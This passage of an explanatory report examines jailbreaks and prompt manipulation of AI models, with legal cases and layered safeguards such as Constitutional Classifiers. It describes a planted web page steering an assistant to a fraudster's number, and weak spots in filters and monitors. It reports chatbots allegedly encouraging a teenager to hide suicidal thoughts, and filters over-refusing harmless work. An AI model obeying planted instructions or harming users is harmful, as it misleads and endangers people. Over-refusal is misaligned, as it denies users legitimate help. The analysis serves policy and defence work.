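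The study is fairly strong evidence that the training took place, because former members of the two factions gave similar accounts even though the factions are rivals and learned through different contacts. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University who was not an author of the study, says it supports what he had begun to find in his own work. He describes AI as a "force multiplier" that makes existing methods more effective, and thinks it is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

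The evidence on how much the chatbots helped is much weaker. HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former fighters may misremember what a chatbot told them, or credit it with something a human bomb-maker worked out. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* reports that Google disputes the findings, and that its experts reviewed the work and judged the responses too vague to result in misuse. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but former members' memories can't refute it, and only the original conversations could show how useful the responses were.

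The accounts are also old for this technology. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that they cover 2023 and 2024, and that one person could also speak about 2025. They can't show whether the same people would get past the safeguards of late 2026.

Those safeguards are still uneven. In a test that the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026, more than two dozen leading models fully refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. They declined about 80% of the prompts about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. In October, the organisation reported that, of more than 130 models, three in five had failed a similar test. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. Some prompts began with a statement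 that the user was a terrorist, which gave the model a clear reason to refuse.

### When the prompter is the victim

The definition of prompt manipulation covers cases where no one intends an attack. For example, a person in distress can change a chatbot's behaviour by talking to it honestly for a long time.

Every message and reply becomes part of the context. Suppose a man writes night after night that his situation is hopeless. The chatbot's training rewards sympathy, so it agrees that things sound unbearable, and that reply makes another agreeing reply a little more likely. Klein says that people can wear chatbots down over time. He is talking about terrorists, but the model can't easily distinguish their persistence from a desperate person's repeated messages.

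The earlier arithmetic of odds shows how gradual this can be. Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 against a harmful reply, and each exchange multiplies the odds of one by 1.2. The probability of a harmful reply is still about 0.6% after 10 exchanges, but about 60% after 40. These numbers are invented, and a well-trained model should respond more carefully to repeated signs of despair, which would push the odds the other way. But the example shows why a safeguard that checks one message at a time could miss the change, since no single message shifts the odds much.

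Shame can make this worse. A person who is ashamed may play down the danger or mention it only indirectly, which removes the signs that a model or filter uses to recognise a crisis. An attacker might hide the same signs on purpose, so the two conversations could look almost identical.

Users who bypass safeguards call for different responses depending on whom the content could harm. Closing the account of someone who wants to build a bomb protects other people, but doing the same to a distressed user protects nobody and might cut him off from the only conversation he is having. A company that treats every bypassed safeguard as an attack will therefore misjudge some of the people most at risk.

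### When someone else's text harms an honest user

A prompt injection can harm a user who has done nothing unusual. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for her bank's helpline. The assistant searches the web and adds several pages to its context, one of which contains a fraudster's instruction to give a different number. If the model follows it, she sees a short, confident answer with the wrong number. She never sees the page, so she cannot notice its odd wording. Because of the assistant's reputation, she is also probably less suspicious of the number than she would be if it came in an unexpected email.

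False content from a manipulated prompt can do harm even if it passes a content filter. A phone number isn't hateful or violent, and neither is a recommendation to buy a particular brand. A filter can detect the fraud only if it can check the number against the correct one or detect the planted instruction.

A single planted page can reach many people. If 10,000 customers ask questions that retrieve it and the model follows the instruction 2% of the time, 200 of them get the fraudster's number. The actual total might be close to zero or close to 10,000, because the same model reads the same page each time and tends to respond the same way. Success rates from contests and benchmarks measure attacks on test systems, not how many members of the public have lost money.

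### Losses to deployers and their customers

Deployers can lose money and customers when their products generate harmful content. The Grok case shows that they may also benefit, at least for a while. On 6 January, in the middle of the surge, X's head of product announced that the platform had just seen the highest engagement in its history. He didn't mention the images, so the connection is unproven, but a company whose traffic is rising has less reason to act quickly. X and xAI also faced bans, investigations in several countries, and restrictions on a feature they had just launched.

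X is unusual because it belongs to the company that trains Grok. A shop that rents a model from a large developer can't retrain it, but customers will still blame the shop for what its assistant writes. The shop also depends on the developer's safeguards working for other users. When a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model, customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak lost access too.

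### Do safeguards protect speakers of every language?

Protection is probably weaker in less-used languages. Wei and colleagues argued that models learn skills from pretraining that their safety training doesn't fully cover, and a language can be one of those skills. A model's pretraining data may include enough Hausa for it to answer questions in the language, while its safety training includes few Hausa examples of requests it should refuse. Filters and automated judges could have the same gap, in which case tests might miss harmful answers.

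The size of the gap in current models is much less clear, and an overall success rate doesn't show it. Suppose 98% of manipulated requests are in English and 2% are in another language, and a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the English requests and 10% of the others. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%, only slightly higher than the rate for English alone. A fair test would put the same requests to a model in each language and have fluent speakers judge the answers.

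The consequences of weak safeguards in one language also depend on who the victim is. An attacker can choose whichever language works best, perhaps with a translation tool, so a gap in one language exposes targets everywhere. People in distress usually write in the language they think in. If the safeguards in that language are weak, these users can't switch to better ones and probably don't know that better ones exist.

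The Grok data can't fill this gap. Bouchaud found that the overwhelming majority of posts mentioning Grok were in English, followed by Spanish and Portuguese, so his image figures mostly reflect what English speakers requested.

### Who is missing from the data

Researchers could estimate the number of Grok images because Grok posted them publicly. They had no such access to images made in Grok's app and on its website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app and website to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Someone depicted in an image made there and shared in a private group may never find out. Researchers can also lose access to public data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

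Other victims are missing from the record because the harm leaves no obvious sign that a model was used. A pensioner who loses her savings to a well-written message can report the fraud but not how the criminal wrote it. A distressed user's conversations are private, and he may not see himself as a victim. Juelich could study Boko Haram because some of its members had left and she had spent almost a decade building trust. Armed groups without defectors, or without a researcher like her, don't appear in the record, so their absence isn't evidence that they avoid AI.

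Incident counts have all these gaps too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that turns press coverage into incident records. The OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) has an AI-generated summary stating that chatbots directly improved the group's capabilities, although the study did not measure any improvement. That record covers at least two years of activity by two factions, but it adds only as much to the total as a record of one altered photo would.

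A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations or the number of people exposed. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents one year and 100 the next. Each user may have become more likely to misuse the product, the number of users may have doubled, or journalists may have started looking for cases. To tell these apart, researchers would need usage figures from the companies and a method of finding cases that doesn't depend on the news.

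## Who is held responsible for the content?

The office worker who jailbroke an image tool to get a sexual picture of his colleague is clearly responsible for it. People disagree about whether the companies behind the tool share that responsibility. This matters to the colleague because the man may be unable to pay compensation. In other cases, the victim may never learn who wrote the prompt.

### The argument for blaming only the manipulator

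The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The manipulator chose to produce the content, and the company tried to prevent it.
2. He broke the terms of use, the conditions on which the company let him use the model.
3. His deliberate act interrupts the chain of causes between the company's conduct and the harm.
4. Therefore he alone is responsible.

A user who chooses to manipulate a prompt is responsible for the harmful content that results, but others may be responsible too. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the reception desk and a thief uses them, the guests can reasonably blame both. Developers also make choices, such as how much refusal training to do and whether to release a model that testers can easily jailbreak. The case for blaming users for their choice is weakest when a distressed user wears down a chatbot's safeguards over many conversations, perhaps without meaning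 to.

The terms of use are a contract between the company and the user. They let the company close the user's account and perhaps recover money from him, but the colleague never agreed to them, and someone who plants instructions on a web page may not have either. A clause that forbids jailbreaking also suggests the company expected people to try it.

The premise about causation has the most support in law, since courts have often treated a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a third party's act, even a crime, does not excuse a careless person if the likelihood of that act is what made the conduct careless. Safeguards exist largely to stop people who want harmful content, so a company with careless safeguards can't easily claim that manipulation was unforeseeable.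 That claim would be even harder to make after a test like FAR.AI's, which put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at about $58.

Foreseeability alone can't be enough to make a developer liable. A knife manufacturer can foresee stabbings, and a model developer can foresee jailbreaks, since testers have jailbroken even the best-protected models. If every foreseeable misuse created liability, a developer would have to pay even when an expert had spent months defeating excellent safeguards. Courts therefore also consider which precautions were reasonable.

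### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a filter would cost an image service $200,000 a year and block harmless requests worth another $100,000 to its users, so the burden, B, is $300,000. The filter would prevent 40 sexual pictures of real people a year, and a court values the harm of each at $20,000. The expected loss from leaving out the filter is then $800,000, which is more than B, so leaving it out is negligent. If people could get around the filter so easily that it prevented only 10 pictures, the expected loss would be $200,000 and leaving it out would not be negligent. Putting a dollar value on humiliation is crude, but the example shows why a company's liability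 may depend on how well the available safeguards resist manipulation and how many harmless requests they block.

Legal scholars such as Guido Calabresi have argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid accidents at the lowest cost. The manipulator could have prevented the harm simply by not asking for the picture, but the threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who is anonymous, abroad or penniless. The colleague could do nothing to protect herself. The developer can improve a safeguard once and protect everyone, so under this argument liability would often fall on the developer. A shop that rents the model can do much less, so the argument doesn't support treating every company in the chain alike.

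A weaker argument for holding deployers responsible is that they profit from access, including access by people who misuse it, so it seems fair that they should bear some of the cost. A phone company also earns money from fraudsters' calls, but few people think it should compensate every victim. Profit is a better reason to require a company to carry insurance than to find it at fault.

Shared responsibility need not be equal. Suppose a court awards the colleague $100,000 and finds the man 80% responsible and the company 20%. If the man has no money, the company pays $20,000 under a rule that limits each defendant to its own share, or the full $100,000 under a rule that makes each liable for the whole award. American states differ on which rule they use, and the rule can matter as much to the victim as the percentages.

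### Raine v. OpenAI

In the best-known test of these arguments, the user was himself the victim. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, as described in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), alleges that ChatGPT fostered a psychological dependence in Adam, encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, and gave him explicit instructions. The parents claim defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence, deceptive business practices and wrongful death.

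The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own monitoring, which allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Adam was 16.

*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, by Orlins, a public defender who strongly criticises OpenAI, summarises the company's November 2025 response. OpenAI argued that Adam broke its terms of use, that he was under 18 and lacked parental consent, and that he got around its safeguards by giving a fictional purpose for his questions. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was in effect blaming Adam for using the chatbot the way it was designed to be used.

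OpenAI's defence relies on both its terms of use and causation. Its weakness is that, according to the family, Adam got around the model's refusals but not the monitoring. If OpenAI's systems kept flagging his messages, they detected the danger despite the fictional purpose he gave, and OpenAI has to explain why the conversations continued.

Of the 377 flags, only 181 (48%) had a confidence above 50%, and 23 (6%) had one above 90%. A service with hundreds of millions of users will flag many people who are in no danger, so the steep rise in flags on one child's account is stronger evidence than any single flag. The crisis referrals support OpenAI's claim that it had working safeguards, but they also suggest that the model repeatedly detected a risk.

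The family also points to a change in OpenAI's rules. According to Orlins, OpenAI removed self-harm from a list of prohibited content two months before Adam's death, and the proportion of his chats about self-harm then rose tenfold. The timing fits the family's explanation, but his condition could also have worsened for other reasons.

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's circumvention defence yet. California has grouped together a growing number of similar state cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one such case joined a dozen others. In April 2026, a federal judge let a related suit over the same deaths proceed alongside the state case, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable.

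Some newer lawsuits leave less room for blaming the user. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes one on behalf of a 15-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly led him, unprompted, into conversations that presented death as freedom. If that is accurate, he did not manipulate the model into producing this content.

Another October 2026 suit alleges that ChatGPT gave Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, a plan for stopping her medication, and that she died as a result. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her family points out that OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the stricter safeguard.

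This is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but it doesn't show how well the rule would have worked or how many useful answers it would have blocked. IBTimes UK reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so even a small rate of needless refusals would affect many people. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, but it had not yet answered in court.

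### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has ruled on whether the user or the company is responsible for a chatbot's output, though in a copyright case. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs when users simply asked for them.

According to a German summary by PwC, OpenAI argued that each user was the maker of the output text because it arose only from the user's prompt. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that OpenAI also said the model's weights remain fixed after training, while its outputs depend on prompts and sampling.

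On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court rejected this argument. It held OpenAI responsible because the company had trained the models on the lyrics, designed their architecture and operated them, while the users had entered only simple prompts. The models therefore significantly influenced the output, according to the court's explanation, which is reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

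OpenAI's description of how a model works was correct but incomplete. Its argument resembles the input test, since a different prompt would not have produced the lyrics. The court's reasoning is closer to the training test, since a model that had never learned the lyrics would not have reproduced them in response to the same prompt. The lyrics pass both tests, so the need for a prompt doesn't make the user solely responsible.

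The ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for a jailbreak. The court relied partly on the simplicity of the prompts, so a company could argue that a user who works for hours to defeat a safeguard contributes much more to the output. Copied lyrics are also easier to trace to training than new hateful text, because a court can compare them with the original.

OpenAI had appealed by April 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the court misunderstood AI models, which learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that users can simply retrieve. The Munich court has since taken a similar view of Suno, an AI music generator. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it found that Suno infringed copyright through its outputs as well as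 its training. The two rulings show that the court's approach is consistent, but higher courts may still reject it.

### Does American platform immunity cover generated text?

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network.

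Section 230's protection doesn't extend to information that the service itself creates or develops, even in part. A chatbot's operator seems to do that when the model composes a new answer. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the immunity for this reason. His remark isn't binding, and the court decided the case without ruling on section 230, so the question remains unsettled.

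A company would have a better argument for immunity under section 230 if the user supplied most of the harmful content. If a user pastes in his own libel and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the libel is still largely his. A jailbreak can fall anywhere between that case and one in which the model writes detailed instructions the user didn't already know. How hard it was to get past the safeguards isn't decisive, because section 230 concerns who created the information.

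Claimants can also sue over the product's design, which avoids the question of who published the text. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable.

A 2023 Senate bill would have removed section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI, but it did not become law. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. California already bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a user's manipulation caused it.

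SB 3444, a bill introduced in 2026, would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in favor of the bill in April and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

### Testing and mitigation under the EU's AI Act

American courts mostly consider responsibility after somebody has suffered harm, whereas the EU's AI Act also requires precautions. Since August 2025, it has imposed special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

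Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial tests. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Adversarial tests would naturally include manipulated prompts, so a developer can't comply by checking only how its model answers plain requests.

These duties don't require a model to resist every jailbreak. They concern large-scale risks, so a developer might have to investigate a universal jailbreak for weapons requests but not an isolated insulting message. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Article 55 does not itself give victims compensation, though evidence of a breach might help them in a national court.

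### The EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems

Since 2 December, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that violators face fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Individuals can complain to regulators or go directly to court.

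The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the exact text. A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and "correct observed or reported misuse".

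This wording largely rules out the defence that only the manipulator is responsible. Prompt manipulation is foreseeable and changes no weights, so it would not normally count as a significant technical modification. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifically include foreseeable circumvention of safeguards. They list suitable measures such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection, so a company can use both training-time and inference-time defences.

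It is less clear how effective the safeguards have to be. The article requires them to prevent the material "reliably", but under the recitals it can be enough that they sufficiently reduce its likelihood and match the state of the art. If a manipulated request succeeds once in 200 attempts, a company could call its safeguards reliable, while a regulator could reply that a persistent user will probably succeed within a day. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

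The ban on using these systems applies to a "deployer" who uses one to make such material. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, not the company that offers it, and excludes personal, non-professional use. The office worker would therefore probably fall outside this ban if he made the picture for his own amusement, but he could still face prosecution or a lawsuit under other laws.

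Much of the content in the Grok case might also fall outside the ban, which covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither, so many bikini pictures would be lawful under this rule, however humiliating. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises legislators for rushing the bans and bypassing the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing prohibitions, though EDRi accepts that the bans are meant to address real harms.

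### Compensation for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. That description might cover a teenager who gets around a chatbot's safeguards, but it fits a criminal who spends days on a jailbreak less well.

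If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim. The company can't exclude its liability through its terms of use either. But a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so in a case like Raine's a company could still argue that the user was partly at fault.

The directive will help only some victims. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The colleague's humiliation would qualify only if it caused a recognised psychological condition. The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". Courts have not yet decided whether this exclusion covers harmful chatbot advice. A company might argue that the advice is just information, while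 a claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated it.

### Are open-weight developers treated differently?

European rules partly take into account that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

| Rule | Developer that runs the model itself | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Must test the model and mitigate risks | Same duties |
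| AI Act, other general-purpose models | Must document the model for regulators and other companies | Exempt from these documentation duties if the release is genuinely free and open |
| Ban on sexual deepfake systems | Must have adequate safeguards and correct misuse | Must have adequate safeguards, but only corrections that are reasonable for that kind of release |
| Product Liability Directive | Liable for defects | Exempt if it supplies free and open-source software outside commercial activity |

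The allowance for open releases reflects developers' loss of control over a model once they publish its weights, but they choose to accept that loss. If publishing the weights reduced their duties without raising the standard they must meet before release, developers would benefit from making misuse harder to correct. The rule on deepfakes limits this problem because it requires developers to have adequate safeguards in place when they offer a system.

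If a business builds a free model into a commercial product, a victim may be able to sue that business under the Product Liability Directive even though the model's developer is exempt. It is unclear how this exemption, which covers non-commercial software, applies to a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals has changed the weights, and so has a larger role than a user who only writes a prompt.

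### Does liability discourage companies from recording jailbreaks?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help claimants prove negligence. Such a record can matter in court. The Raine family's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies on the company's own flags.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most direct example is a report that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI in October 2025. It described a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could an understaffed or disorganised safety team, as he and Gleave acknowledge. OpenAI's brief support for SB 3444 shows that it cared about liability, but does not show that it left any reports unrecorded.

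Other evidence suggests that liability is not the main influence. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for some jailbreak reports even though they also face lawsuits. Anthropic's terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks are much more open than its terms for reporting weapons-related ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that difference to external pressure after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

The incentive also depends on what a company does with a report. Suppose a jailbreak would lead to ten claims of $1 million each. Without a record of the problem, the company expects to lose 10% of them, for an expected cost of $1 million. A record raises its chance of losing each claim to 30%, but if fixing the jailbreak cuts the number of claims to two, the expected cost falls to $600,000. If the fix prevented only half the claims, the expected cost would be $1.5 million. With these invented numbers,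 recording the report saves money only if the fix prevents more than two-thirds of the claims.

Ignoring a report is also risky, because the researcher keeps a copy and can prove that the company received it. Under the EU's deepfake ban, a company that ignores reported misuse also weakens its claim that it has adequate safeguards. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

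The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. A good test would compare how many reports companies record before and after a change in liability law. For now, outsiders don't have the figures to do this.

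## What can reduce the risk after a model has been deployed?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, but this takes time and may not fully work. The developer can also put safeguards around the model. Large developers run several at once, because each relies on different information and misses different things. A request to a well-protected model can be subject to seven safeguards, the first of which applies before the user types anything.

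### From the login page to the account review

The first safeguard is to limit who gets access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security professionals a less restricted service. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, the programme's Blue tier removes the cyber filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model itself can still refuse some requests. The Red tier adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes stricter limits for accounts that the company considers higher-risk. Vetting helps a company check who opened an account, but that person may later make harmful requests, or somebody may steal the password.

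The deployer can also use the system prompt to ask the model to be cautious, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a protective prompt delayed the manipulation by about one sentence.

An input filter is a separate model that checks the user's message before the main model answers. It can stop an openly dangerous request, but because it checks only the message, it can miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply.

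If a message passes the input filter, the main model may still refuse it. Unlike the filter, the model has the whole context. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse.

A monitor can check a model's activations while the model writes its answer. OpenAI calls such monitors activation classifiers. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the ones on GPT-5.6 pause the answer if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a second check decides whether to continue. Kumari adds that they can block calls to tools, which matters most for agents. Disguised wording may get past a text filter but still leave traces in the activations. However, Chua and colleagues found that requests disguised as code barely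 activated the harm signal they measured, so some disguises will probably get past these monitors too.

An output filter checks the answer, usually as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway, though the user may already have read the first part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test in which a software mistake let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. OpenAI (2025) also checks images and audio in real time, and uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation to detect child abuse material. Newly generated images aren't on these blocklists, so detecting them requires a classifier.

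Finally, the company can review accounts afterwards. OpenAI scans users' content and behaviour with automated tools, assesses the accounts they flag, and can withdraw access. Its monitoring of high-risk users now considers more context, which should help it detect someone who spreads a harmful task over many innocent-looking chats. A deployer can also label each customer's requests with an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one suspicious customer without blocking the others. However, OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, so it is more useful against a long cyberattack than against a single sexual image.

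Combining safeguards reduces risk only to the extent that they miss different requests. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same requests because the same disguise works on each, 10% still get through.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The developers first write a constitution, a list of what to allow (such as recipes for mustard) and what to block (such as recipes for mustard gas). A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers of both kinds. The developers vary these examples, partly by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train an input filter and an output filter on the results. When a new danger appears, they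 can edit the list and retrain the filters.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too small an increase to rule out chance.

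An earlier prototype resisted attacks by refusing so many requests that it could not have been sold as a product. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, 183 active testers found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the testers' prompts to measure what each part contributed. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training only lowered this to 14%. An input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is low for an unprotected model, probably because many testers had changed the questions so much that even a full answer was no longer harmful.

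In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model protected by classifiers. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which is feedback real attackers would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a real product.

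### The 2026 versions

The 2025 filters judged prompts and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the prompt. This took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first stage that uses less compute, checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

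In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the main model's own activations. If a is the list of activations at a given token, the probe computes

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

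| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a high-risk weakness here if it gets the protected model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final version's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500.

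The saving is large, and Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1%. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

The gain in security is also uncertain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses, so there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new design were no more secure. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final version. The paid testers didn't find one in the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

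OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. They work alongside a monitor that also has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a model that reasons about OpenAI's policy then decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI has said that this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power in some launches. Astra's 91.5% measures the model's own refusals, not how well the classifiers work.

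OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute still found some universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing.

### Fable 5's safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the company blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This blocks a range of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin" and made much larger than for any earlier model.

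In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and allow benign work, such as debugging. For now, it also aims to block high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. The margin falls mostly on the fourth category, low-risk tasks such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic considers these tasks more useful to defenders than attackers, but still blocks a large fraction of them. The margin helps because a weak jailbreak, which makes a request look only slightly safer, may unlock only tasks within it.

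Because harmful requests are rare, a filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
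|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, false alarms on 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Same filter with a wider margin: catches 99%, false alarms on 5% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Better filter: catches 95%, false alarms on 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

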